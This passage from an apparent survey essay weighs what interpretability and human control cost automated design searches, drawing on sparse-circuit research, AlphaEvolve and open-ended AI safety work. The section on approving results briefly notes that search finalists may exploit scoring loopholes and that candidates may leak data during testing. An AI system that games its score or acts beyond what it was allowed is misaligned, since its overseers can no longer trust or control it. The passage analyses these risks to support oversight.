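Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI applied a much stricter requirement to transformers, the kind of network behind language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they forced nearly all of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, reducing the share they kept during the first half of training. Their sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. The researchers fixed the layers in advance, but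 training searched for both which connections to keep and how strong they should be.

The models learned to predict Python code. To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest "circuit", a set of internal units and the connections between them, that could do it. They froze every unit outside the circuit at its average value and required a loss of 0.15, equivalent to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. At equal overall capability, the circuits in the sparse models had roughly one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary dense models.

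The quotation-mark circuit has 12 units and nine connections. One neuron responds to either kind of opening mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head, which moves information between places in the text, uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second. The copied value determines which mark the model writes.

Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model write one bracket where it needed two. When they tested this, the full model made that mistake, as did dense models of similar capability. Predicting a failure nobody had seen is strong evidence that the researchers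 understood the circuit, and neither XNAS nor NASXNet offers anything comparable. But each circuit took a researcher about a day to interpret, and the team had picked three that looked simple.

Gao and colleagues estimate that the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. C(B) compares performance at the same budget, so we have to convert this ratio into a difference in loss. If a tenfold increase in computing lowers a dense model's loss by about 10%, which is close to measured rates for language models, a dense model with the sparse model's budget would have a loss 19% to 27% lower than the sparse model's. That is a large difference in this field, though the conversion is rough.

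Some of the overhead comes from hardware. A current graphics processor does about 16 times as much arithmetic per second on dense blocks of numbers as on anything else, and scattered nonzero weights can't use the fast units efficiently. The researchers expect improvements but argue that even specialised chips could never close the gap, because fetching scattered weights takes extra wiring. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao describes having to train a new model as a downside the team accepts in exchange for clean circuits, not as the method's purpose. The team would rather use small sparse models to learn what to look for in dense ones.

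### Small circuits can mislead

Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability, and later work found problems with it. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, although on one of three tasks the advantage was small and only some sparse models had it. Drori then tried a nonsense task, in which the right next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The circuit-finding method found a circuit of about 30 units that chose the right word more than 95% of the time, even though the model had no reason to have learned the task. The circuit for the real task of choosing "he" or "she" had about 10 units.

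In another test, the model had to choose the pronoun that matched the first of two names in a sentence. In all the examples that Drori used to find circuits, the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many of the circuits did this, and failed when both names had the same gender. The full model gave the correct pronoun a probability of 81% in those cases, so it must have worked differently. A person who studied one of these circuits would therefore have a clear but incorrect explanation of how the full model chooses pronouns.

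Drori blames the method of extracting circuits and draws no conclusion about sparse training. The study also set unused units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values, and Drori suspects this made the circuits less faithful. The bracket prediction is less vulnerable to this criticism because the researchers confirmed it on the full model.

Making a network sparse doesn't always make its circuits smaller. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from trained image-classifying transformers, then retrained what was left. Accuracy stayed within a few percentage points of the original with 70% of the weights gone, and fell by about twenty points with 90% gone. The remaining weights formed more clearly separated groups. But the circuit for recognising a given class, which used 15% of the original model's units on average, grew by 0.6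 to 0.8 percentage points.

Counting connections would have hidden this. The circuits in the pruned models contained a third to a ninth as many weights as before, simply because the whole network had fewer. A team relying on that count could give up twenty points of accuracy and believe it had made the model easier to understand, even though a reader would have just as many units to interpret. Gao and colleagues also counted connections, but they compared models of equal capability and could explain several circuits in words. Their models were sparse for much of training, which may be why the units ended up with clearer roles. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports this, finding that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights in such models could be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

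Dense networks may also be less opaque than people assume. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that describing a language model's computation takes about as few ordinary neurons as features extracted with a sparse autoencoder, a separate tool. If so, an interpretability constraint adds less understanding than a comparison with a complete black box would suggest.

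### Does the loss grow with scale?

When Gao and colleagues made a weight-sparse model wider but kept the same number of nonzero weights, both its capability and its interpretability improved. A wider model has more places to put each connection, so fewer tasks have to share a neuron. Larger models therefore give up less capability at a given level of interpretability.

More capable models need more nonzero weights, and the researchers could not preserve interpretability beyond tens of millions of them. Longer training didn't solve this problem, because it made the models more capable but generally made their circuits larger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists the problem as a challenge.

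A milder constraint limits how many neurons can be active at once and leaves the weights alone. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) measured its effect on 35 combinations of M, which multiplies the width of the layers, and K, the number of active neurons. The loss approximately followed

loss = c × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where c is a constant. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by a factor of 8^0.015, or about 3%. Making the layers 2.3 times as wide cancels this. The price is therefore modest, at least within the range tested, but wider layers use more memory and usually more computing, so the two models don't have equal budgets. The paper also treats highly sparse models as interpretable because they are sparse, which is the assumption that failed in Zhang's experiments with weights.

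The most optimistic result comes from Guide Labs, a company that sells interpretable models. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) placed a layer of more than 33,000 named concepts just before a language model's output. Each concept adds to or subtracts from the score of each possible next word, so a user can see which concepts mattered and turn one up or down. They trained models with and without this layer across a thousandfold range of training compute. They report that the layer reduces performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models scale, and that the concepts match human concepts better in larger models.

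This is the right kind of comparison, but the claim depends on what stays fixed. A constant percentage increase in loss would apply equally at every scale, but the paper also describes a fixed shift in the "compute-optimal scaling exponents", which could mean something else. If the exponent relating loss to computing fell from 0.050 to 0.048, for example, the constrained model would fall behind by another 0.5% with every tenfold increase in computing. If the exponents instead describe how best to divide computing between model size and training data, the shift doesn't directly show how much the loss increases.

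The largest model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing. The difference in computing could explain all or only part of the gap.

The requirement is also much weaker than OpenAI's. The concept layer makes up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and a conventional transformer computes how strongly to activate each concept. Another channel carries information that the named concepts don't capture. A user can learn that the model produced a word because the concept "contract law" was active, and can suppress that concept. But to find out why it was active, the user would have to study the other 96% of the network.

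## Do searches over readable code find worse algorithms than searches over neural networks?

Nobody has written an image classifier that works well as a short program, so the searches in the previous section could only choose among networks. A learning algorithm is a rule for updating an agent, such as a network that controls a walking robot, after each batch of experience. Learning algorithms allow a closer comparison because people have written good ones in a few lines of code, and a search can look for better ones either as code or as neural networks. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of search on the same tasks.

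Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. A common hand-written rule is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). For each action the agent took, let r be its new probability divided by its old one. Let A be its advantage, meaning how much better the action turned out than the agent's average. Each update tries to maximise

rA − drift(r, A)

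The first term rewards making good actions more likely and bad ones less likely. The drift is a penalty on large changes. PPO uses

drift(r, A) = max(0, [r − clip(r)] × A)

where clip(r) is r held between 0.8 and 1.2. If A = 2 and r = 1.5, the drift is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, and the total is 3 − 0.6 = 2.4. The total at r = 1.2 is also 2.4, so once a good action is 20% more likely than before, the update gains nothing by raising its probability further.

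### Earlier learned rules

In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) searched for a complete update rule represented as a neural network, called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG). Although LPG was trained only on toy problems, it also achieved what they call non-trivial performance on Atari games. Human designers normally build in value functions, which estimate future reward. LPG learned its own alternative within a network of about 200,000 weights.

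In 2022, Lu and colleagues kept PPO's overall form and evolved a network, Learned Policy Optimisation (LPO), to replace only the drift. According to *Learning to Optimize for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they showed that LPO generalised to unseen settings. They then did symbolic distillation by hand, writing a closed formula that imitates the network, which they called discovered policy optimisation. This was probably feasible because the drift depends only on r and A, so a person can see the whole function in a single plot.

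Chen and colleagues (2023) searched over formulas from the start, so they didn't have to translate a network. They were looking for an optimiser, the part of training that decides how far to move each weight, and found one they named Lion. A single run evaluated 30,000 formulas, even though it started from hand-written optimisers. Goldie and colleagues point out that scoring is quick in the supervised learning that Lion was designed for, while reinforcement learning needs a compute-intensive simulation for each score. Formulas are also hard to test in parallel on a graphics processor, because each one has different steps. Goldie and colleagues therefore left direct search over formulas out of their comparison.

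*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar et al., *Nature*, October 2025) went back to searching over neural networks. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) describes its learning rule as a neural "teacher" that takes in the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs the action probabilities and predictions that the agent should aim for. If the rule is state of the art, as the title claims, then some of the best learning rules are ones that nobody can read. That doesn't tell us how much performance a team would lose by requiring code. To measure this, researchers would have to give a code search the same training games and the same amount of computing, which few groups could afford. Gaspard's attempt to train such a rule used small inputs because the budget didn't allow for images.

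### The same rule as a network, a formula or code

Goldie and colleagues evolved most of their rules as networks first. In each round they tried 64 random variations of the weights, trained agents with each one, and used the agents' final reward as fitness. They then fitted formulas of up to 40 or 60 symbols to the network's outputs to translate it into a formula. For the code version, they gave OpenAI's language model o3-mini a hand-written rule to start from and a short description of the inputs. The model proposed a new rule, received its score, and then proposed another.

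The searches scored rules either on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, or on MinAtar, a set of four simplified Atari games. The researchers then tested the winning rules on ten tasks, including three other robots, a pole-balancing problem and a survival game.

For LPO, the learned drift, the code did significantly worse than the network on the training tasks but better than every other version on new ones. Goldie and colleagues find this unsurprising because the code stays close to PPO, which works on a wide range of tasks. The formula did about as well as the network. It sometimes generalised slightly better, but so did a second network trained to imitate the first, and that second network is no easier to read. The small gain probably comes from the copying and isn't evidence for readable rules.

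The simplest optimiser tested has eight inputs: a weight, its gradient (how the loss changes as the weight changes) and six running averages of past gradients. Code outperformed the neural network on both the training tasks and the new ones, although on Ant the network had failed to learn. The code also had a learning rate, a number that scales every step, which was tuned separately for each task, including the "new" ones. The tuned values ranged from 0.00025 for pole balancing to 1.17 for Space Invaders. The network had no such setting and had to produce the right step size itself, so some of the code's lead on new tasks comes from extra information about those tasks. The LPO result is less open to this objection because the only setting added to its code was PPO's clipping range, which was the same for every task.

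OPEN, a more elaborate optimiser, has about 20 inputs, including the stage of training, the depth of the layer and a measure of how inactive a neuron is. Both readable versions failed badly. Symbolic regression couldn't search so many variables and produced almost constant formulas. The language model couldn't use the extra inputs correctly even when their meanings were explained, and many of its proposals produced errors.

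Goldie and colleagues also tested a version of OPEN with memory. The language model started from Adam, a standard optimiser, and its code beat the network on new tasks, again with a tuned learning rate. But the code was very close to Adam, and attempts to use more of the inputs made it perform much worse. A formula was not feasible because 20 steps of history would have required more than 380 variables. LPG had no readable version because there was no suitable hand-written rule for the language model to start from.

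Goldie and colleagues ran each search only once because of the expense. They trained agents from 16 random starting points with each winning rule, so their error bars reflect variation in agent training but not in the search. C(B) is an average over searches, and a second search might have found a much better or worse rule. A language-model search also evaluates only tens of rules in total, while the network search tried 64 in every round. The code's deficit on LPO's training tasks may therefore overstate how much a code requirement would reduce performance at equal budgets.

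The failure on OPEN may be partly due to the limits of o3-mini, a small model from early 2025. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did better as the underlying language model improved.

The symbolic regression program normally chooses a formula by weighing accuracy against length. Goldie and colleagues consistently got better agents when they ignored length and chose the formula that imitated the network most accurately.

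### What a reader can find in the rules

Goldie and colleagues rated the interpretability of networks as bad, formulas as medium and code as good. They judged this subjectively, without testing readers. Formulas scored lower than code because they contain many unexplained constants, while the code comes with plain-text explanations from the language model. They also published the rules, so we can check what a reader would learn from them.

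The code for LPO trained on Ant replaces PPO's drift with

|A| × (log r − 0.2)²

for good actions once log r exceeds 0.2, and a mirror image of this for bad ones. Differentiating shows that the penalty never cancels more than about 60% of the gain from raising r. The code therefore always rewards making a good action more likely, whereas PPO stops at r = 1.2. For bad actions, it stops rewarding a reduction at about r = 0.6, where PPO stops at 0.8.

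The code trained on MinAtar has a different gap. With x = (log r)/0.2, it computes

drift = max(0, A × [x²/2 − log(1 + x²/2)])

For good actions this works much like PPO, since the reward for raising r disappears at about 1.19. But the bracket is never negative, so when A is negative the product can't be positive, the drift is zero, and nothing limits how far an update can cut the probability of a bad action. The language model's comment on this line, "Multiply by advantage and enforce non-negativity", is accurate but omits this consequence. Either gap might have hurt performance on the training tasks, though testing this would take further experiments. An engineer could find both gaps in a few minutes and know which term to change, which would be much harder with a network.

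The formula distilled from OPEN after training on Ant is even easier to understand. It comes to roughly

−0.00041 − 0.00014 × noise

for every weight in the network. The gradient doesn't appear in it, so the update has nothing to do with which direction would improve the agent. This rule is fully interpretable and useless.

The code for OPEN trained on Ant is longer, with ten commented steps that each look reasonable. Step 9, commented only as "normalization by dormancy", divides the update by a neuron's dormancy score plus 0.0000001. If the score is zero, the update becomes ten million times larger. Goldie and colleagues don't attribute the rule's failure to this step, but a reviewer would want to check it before using the rule.

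### AlphaEvolve in production

Google's engineers chose readable code over a neural network for the company's Borg scheduler. AlphaEvolve's rule for ranking machines takes four lines of code. On average, it recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle. By May 2025 the rule had been in production for over a year, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

Novikov and colleagues write that they chose this rule over one from deep reinforcement learning, which would have used a neural network to rank the machines. They say that the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy.

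The paper gives no figures for the rejected reinforcement learning approach, so we can't tell how large the difference was or how much computing each search used. A large enough network could imitate the four-line rule almost exactly, so the best possible network can't be much worse than the rule. If the code did better, the reinforcement learning search either failed to find a network that good or found one that performed worse on new workloads. The code search also had the advantage of starting from the rule Google was already using.

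AlphaEvolve's other deployments show improvements over human designs, not over neural networks. Novikov and colleagues used it to evolve a rule for dividing up large matrix multiplications in the training of Gemini, Google's language model. The rule made this operation 23% faster on average than an expert-designed one did, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues reported that another evolved rule had reduced the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20%. These are Google's own figures, and an opaque rule might have done better or worse.

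A search over code can also produce an opaque design. Novikov and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to a neural network that plans the flow of power through electricity grids, and the share of problems for which the network found a feasible solution rose from 14% to over 88%. Engineers can read the code that AlphaEvolve changed, but the plans still come from the network. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) announced a version for outside customers, which Google made generally available in July 2026. Companies that adopt it may end up with both readable and opaque designs.

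Engineers can also adopt a design they find strange if they have another way to check it. In the 2026 account, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean says AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of AI chips. A team that accepted only circuits its engineers found intuitive would have rejected this one. Dean doesn't quantify the efficiency gain, so we can't say how much that team would have lost.

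### Does asking for simplicity slow the search?

Novikov and colleagues found that adding extra scores often improves the main one, so adding a simplicity score might not lower the main score and could even raise it. But they give no figures for this and don't single out simplicity. They suggest that extra scores help by supplying more varied ideas. If so, a simplicity score would help only if the simple programs contained ideas that the high-scoring ones lacked.

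The controlled tests of AlphaEvolve don't settle the question. The researchers removed five features in turn, including the evolutionary process and the stronger language model, but not the extra scores. One test suggests that a restriction can hurt performance. AlphaEvolve was evolving a program that searches for fast ways to multiply matrices, and it did worse with the same computing budget when it could change only the program's loss function instead of the whole file. The researchers imposed this limit to test the system, not to make its output readable. But a smaller change is easier to review, and a team that restricted AlphaEvolve for that reason would have got worse results on this problem.

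### Code that people can read but don't understand

FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, evolved rules for packing items that arrive one at a time into as few bins as possible. Its developers said its programs tend to be interpretable. Herrmann and Pallez (2025) examined the rules in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* and concluded that they are readable but largely opaque, even to experts.

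The easier of the two rules analysed is a list of 11 conditions for bins of capacity 150 and items of size 20 to 100. Each condition gives a bin a priority based on the space that would be left in it. Several never affect the result, and the rest reduce to placing each item in the fullest bin that would have at most about 7 units left or, if there is no such bin, in the first that would have more than 21 left.

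Suppose an item of size 50 arrives and the only open bin has room for 65. The usual method, Best Fit, puts the item there and leaves a gap of 15, which is too small for any later item because the smallest items have size 20. The evolved rule opens a new bin instead and keeps the old one for an item that fits it more closely. On 1,000 test cases with 500 items each, the evolved rule used about 2% fewer bins than Best Fit. With fewer than 90 items, it did worse than Best Fit because there weren't enough later items to fill the bins it had kept open.

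The second rule is only a few lines long but much harder to follow. It scores each bin with the formula

(b − c)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³

where b is the bin's free space, c the largest free space in any bin and s the size of the item. It then reverses the sign for every bin that the item wouldn't fill exactly. Finally, it subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list. The position of a bin in a list has no obvious connection with how well an item fits. Herrmann and Pallez could follow the code up to this last step, but needed several sets of experiments to find out what the whole rule did. Brevity would be a poor proxy for interpretability here, since the shorter rule is the more opaque one.

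Once they understood the evolved rules, Herrmann and Pallez wrote their own rule, which has two adjustable thresholds. They report that it is simpler, performs better and works on a much broader set of problems than the evolved rules. They cite *Beyond the Hype* (2025) as showing that many rules written by language models do poorly outside a narrow group of problems. That paper tested five such rules on 6,064 problems from 12 datasets. The search that produced the evolved rules had missed an interpretable rule that beat them. But Herrmann and Pallez found this rule partly by studying what the search had produced, so their success doesn't show that a search restricted to two thresholds would have found it unaided.

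In mathematics, people can verify a design completely and still not know why it works. The schoolbook method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. A program evolved by AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and uses complex numbers. Anyone can check it by expanding the 48 products and confirming that they combine into the right answer, but that check doesn't explain why 48 multiplications are enough or show whether 47 would be.

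AlphaEvolve also found a method for multiplying a 3 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 7 one with 63 products. In a version that mathematicians later derived from it, the first product is

(a₂₁ + a₂₄) × (b₁₇ − b₃₇ + b₄₇)

and half of this number, with a plus or minus sign, goes into five entries of the answer. Each step is school arithmetic, but no single step has an obvious purpose. The program that found these methods is also made of readable parts. AlphaEvolve changed it 15 times, and the changes include adding random noise, replacing some numbers at random, and penalising values that aren't whole numbers or halves. To learn which changes mattered, someone would have to remove them one at a time and rerun the search.

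Because the methods are explicit lists of products, mathematicians could improve them with algebra. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the need for complex numbers. In March 2026, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) gave a version that reduces rounding errors and needs 284 additions and other minor operations. By September, *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) had brought these down to 204. For large matrices, that cuts the total number of operations by about a quarter:

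9.875 × n^2.79 → 7.375 × n^2.79

where n is the number of rows. C(B) doesn't count later gains like this one.

### Proofs and explanations

A proof can replace testing without making a design easier to understand. Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind used teams of AI agents to search for quantum algorithms that need fewer computing resources. The circuits couldn't be tested by running them, because ordinary computers can't run them and today's quantum processors are too small. The company therefore required the agents to prove every idea in Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, before sharing it with other teams. The resources needed for one circuit for studying nuclear fusion fell by a factor of 11.8, so requiring proofs didn't prevent large improvements. These figures come from the company and don't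 include a search without the proof requirement, which might have found larger improvements.

Van Stein and colleagues want automated searches to deliver explanations as well as algorithms, because current systems rarely show why a generated algorithm works or which of its parts matter. They propose measuring how much each part contributes on different types of problem, and putting the findings into the prompts for the next search. They expect this to speed up progress, but they don't test it. If they are right, the gains over several rounds of search would make up for any performance lost by requiring explanations.

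In *ResearchEVO*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue for keeping explanation out of the search. They write that the best-performing algorithm may not be the most explainable, and that scientists who must explain their work while experimenting will try only what is easy to explain. Their system therefore searches on performance alone, and a language model then writes a research paper about the winner. They tried it on error correction in quantum computers and on neural networks that solve physics equations. In both cases, they describe the winning algorithm's mechanisms as interpretable, so the conflict they designed the system to avoid didn't appear. They don't report a search that also rewarded explainability, so their results don't show whether such a search would find worse algorithms. The system checks that every paper it cites is in its database, but a wrong explanation with real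 citations would pass that check.

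## What does human control of the search cost?

People can control a design without understanding it, so control has drawbacks separate from those of interpretability. People can limit what a system may do, steer the search while it runs, or approve its results. Limits and steering change which designs the search reaches, so they can lower performance directly. Approving results mostly takes working hours, which the search budget B does not include.

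### Limits on what a system may do

In 2016, Google and DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres, and managers decided whether to apply each recommendation. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that this saved around 40% of the energy used for cooling. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators complained that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The companies therefore let a new system apply the settings itself.

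Every five minutes, neural networks take readings from thousands of sensors and predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The system picks the combination with the lowest predicted use that satisfies a set of safety constraints. This is a search over settings instead of designs. A person who approved every choice would have to make 288 decisions a day.

Several controls replace that approval. The system discards any action whose effect it can't predict with confidence. It checks the remaining actions against constraints that the operators wrote, and a separate control system at the data centre checks them again. Operators can return to conventional rules at any time.

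Gamble and Gao say they confined the system to a narrow operating range, giving up some energy savings for safety and reliability, but they don't say how much they gave up. Savings rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later, while the number of training examples grew from roughly 12 million to over 80 million. The companies planned to widen the range later to save more energy.

The difference between the old system's 40% and the new system's 30% doesn't measure how much the limits reduced performance, because the figures come from different systems and periods, and the 30% measures energy per unit of cooling. At the new system's launch, the difference would have been 28 points instead of 10. A fair test would alternate between narrow and wide limits at one site, in similar weather, with the same trained networks.

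The confidence rule probably reduces performance less over time. An untried action may be the best one available, but its effect is also the hardest for the system to predict. With more data, the rule should exclude fewer good actions. Even under these limits, the system surprised the operators by finding that it could use winter weather to make colder water than normal and so reduce the energy needed for cooling.

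### Steering a search while it runs

In interactive evolution, a person takes the place of the fitness function. The search might show 20 pictures, let the user pick a few, and breed the next 20 from those. This is useful when nobody can write down what makes a good result, but users get tired and their choices become less consistent. Human scoring also limits the search to a small number of candidates. At five seconds per picture, 50 generations of 20 take 83 minutes. Evolving Thompson's tone detector took about 250,000 tests, which would take a person 347 hours at the same rate.

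Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, warn that the need for human input can make interactive search too expensive. They also cite a 2014 experiment by Woolley and Stanley that combined interactive evolution with novelty search, which rewards candidates for differing from earlier ones. Human input made that search more efficient. Researchers therefore need to find out which kinds of human input help most, so that a person has to give only a little.

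Topology optimisation decides where to put a fixed amount of material in a structure, usually to minimise compliance, a measure of how much the structure gives under load. *Human-Informed Topology Optimization* (Ha and Carstensen, 2023) describes a way for an engineer to guide this process that can need only one intervention. The algorithm stops after 50 iterations and shows the engineer the emerging shape. The engineer draws an ellipse around any part that looks too thin and sets a larger minimum thickness there. The algorithm then starts again with the new rule and either thickens the part or removes it.

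The test used a short cantilever, a beam fixed at one end. The initial design had two equally thick members. One was in compression and therefore liable to buckle, so the engineer asked for it to be made thicker.

| Design | Compliance (lower is stiffer) | Buckling load factor (higher is stronger) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated search for stiffness | 11.08 | 0.004 |
| The same search with the engineer's change | 18.86 | 0.01 |
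| Automated search for buckling strength | 11.32 | 0.02 |

The engineer's change made the design worse by the search's own score, raising compliance by 70%. But it roughly doubled the buckling load, which the score ignored and the engineer was trying to increase. The automated search for buckling strength did better than the engineer on both measures, but it took 420 minutes, plus any time spent tuning its settings, compared with 20 minutes for the steered search.

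A team that can spare seven hours would therefore lose half the available buckling strength by steering. If the team has only 20 minutes, steering may be the better choice. Ha and Carstensen don't report what the automated buckling search had reached after 20 minutes, so we can't say when its design becomes stronger than the engineer's.

The loss of stiffness also depends on how much of the structure the engineer constrains. In another beam, tripling the minimum thickness everywhere raised compliance by 8.6%, from 94.6 to 102.7. Tripling it only near the supports raised compliance by 3.6%, to 98.0. In a cantilever, compliance was 64.9 when the engineer changed one region and 75.9 with four, an increase of 17%, although the paper's text gives 30.9%.

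Ha and Carstensen warn that poor input can make a design worse, and that the right region isn't always easy to find. They demonstrate the method on benchmark problems but don't test how often practising engineers choose well.

Steering the search has an advantage over editing the finished design, because the algorithm can rearrange the rest of the material around the engineer's change. *AI-Guided Human-In-the-Loop Inverse Design of High Performance Engineering Structures* (Ha, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews in which designers described refining an optimised result by hand, including one who had thickened parts that looked too thin. Other studies found that such changes can undermine the design's performance.

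Ha and colleagues also trained a neural network to suggest which region to change, so that the engineer needs fewer attempts. In one example, the engineer spent 15 seconds adjusting the suggestion, and the final design's buckling load was 39% higher than the initial design's. The whole process took 344 seconds, compared with 329 for the ordinary automated search. But the network learned from artificial examples that always selected the longest member or, in a second version, the most complicated joint. It therefore applies a rule of thumb the researchers chose, and an engineer who accepts its suggestions without much thought gives up some of the control the method was meant to provide.

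### Approving the results

*Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) reports that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to explore nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. If a reviewer needed ten minutes for each program, reviewing 6,000 would take 1,000 hours.

| What the reviewer checks | Programs | Time |
|---|---|---|
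| Every candidate | 6,000 | 1,000 hours |
| The best 20 at the end of each week | 60 | 10 hours |
| The best 20 at the end of the search | 20 | 3 hours 20 minutes |

During a three-week search, one person working 40 hours a week could review only 720 candidates, or 12%. Reviewing all of them in that time would take more than eight people. Most teams will therefore review only the finalists, which adds very little work.

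If the reviewer approves the top-scoring finalist, the review doesn't reduce performance. If not, the team loses the difference in score between that design and the best one the reviewer accepts. The reviewer might also reject all 20 finalists. Suppose 70% of high-scoring designs have a flaw that a reviewer would reject. If the finalists were independent, the chance that all 20 had the flaw would be less than 0.1%. But finalists often descend from the same parent, and searches that use language models tend to stay near their starting program. If all 20 inherited the same code, the chance would be close to 70%, and the team might have to run the search again. A weekly review could catch the flaw after one week instead of three.

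Late review can't recover an acceptable design that the search discarded two weeks earlier, or undo harm that a candidate caused during testing. By the time anyone reads the code, a robot controller may have broken the robot, and a program with network access may have sent data somewhere. If the scoring function has a loophole, every finalist may exploit it. A reviewer with ten minutes for a 2,000-line program would also have to read more than three lines per second.

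In practice, companies combine approval with other controls. At JetBrains, which makes programming tools, engineers decide how to score the candidates, review the results and choose what to release. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius report that AlphaEvolve improved the performance of the company's software by 15–20% under this arrangement. This is a vendor's account of a customer's success, with no comparison to a search without review, but it does show that a team can keep control of these decisions and still get a sizeable gain.

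### When the search has no fixed target

When a search has a fixed target, a person reviewing its finalists knows what it was meant to achieve. Open-ended search has no such target and aims to keep producing new and increasingly complex things, as biological evolution does. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that this creates a tension between creativity and control.

Ecoffet and colleagues start from the premise that a search's incentives are only indirectly linked to its results. An ordinary search for an accurate classifier scores accuracy itself, whereas the designer of an open-ended search chooses conditions that might lead to something valuable. Evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, and human intelligence was one of many results. Humans then acquired desires such as hunger, which helped our ancestors survive but now contributes to obesity. A designer who wants a safe result therefore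 has to consider what the search rewards, what that reward will lead to, and what the resulting agents will want. The paper compares this to regulating an economy.

Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the tension with two imaginary societies that are trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and restricts what they may tell each other. Ecoffet and colleagues think the second society would make much less progress, but that the first might also spread better methods for making biological or nuclear weapons.

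The comparison makes the tension plausible but doesn't show how large it is, because both societies are extremes. Real institutions often restrict only the dangerous part of an activity. Computer security researchers, for example, look for weaknesses freely but try to disclose them responsibly.

The biological evidence is mixed too. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, but the cane toads that people released in Australia to control a pest failed to do so and did great ecological damage. The breeders could choose tame parents in every generation, whereas the people who released the toads changed the ecosystem once and couldn't control what followed. This suggests that repeated selection gives people more control than setting the initial conditions.

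Ecoffet and colleagues offer few firm recommendations and instead propose experiments:

- Run a search for a while, make several copies, and continue each with different random choices. If the copies end up very different, people can't predict much from the early stages.
- Give a controller an exact description of the desired result and train it to choose incentives that lead there. This would test whether anyone could steer the search even if they knew precisely what they wanted.
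- Look for as many different robot behaviours as possible without ever testing one that crashes into a wall.

Researchers could use the wall experiment to measure how much human control limits what the search finds. C(B) can't be calculated for an open-ended search because there is no score, but researchers could run the same number of tests with and without the ban on crashes and compare how many different behaviours each search finds.

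### Later work on open-ended systems

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, give the argument a more exact form. Let L(t, s) be the expected error of an observer who has watched a system until time t and then predicts its output at a later time s. They call a system open-ended if it meets two conditions:

- novelty: for every t < s, there is some later time u with L(t, u) > L(t, s)
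- learnability: for all t < s < u, L(s, u) < L(t, u)

Under the first condition, some later outputs are always harder to predict for an observer who stops watching, so an approval at time t is weak evidence about what the system will do much later. Unpredictable outputs can still be harmless. For example, a system that draws increasingly strange wallpaper patterns could satisfy both conditions. The second condition helps overseers, because someone who keeps watching gets better at predicting later outputs. Together, the conditions favour repeated review over a single approval.

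Sheth and colleagues also claim that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, so that improving any two must make the third worse, but they don't measure this. One of their examples is OpenClaw, an AI agent whose users share add-ons called skills. The collection grew to more than 5,400 skills, and an audit found 512 vulnerabilities. This fits the claim but doesn't test it, since there is no slower-growing collection to compare it with. Such a trilemma also applies only to systems on the Pareto front, because a badly designed system could improve on all three at once.

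Some of the proposed controls would clearly restrict novelty. Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping the search close to behaviours known to be safe, or capping how much more complex each output may be than the last. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) similarly suggests that methods for safe exploration from reinforcement learning could help. Sheth and colleagues accept freer exploration in art and games than in medicine or robotics.

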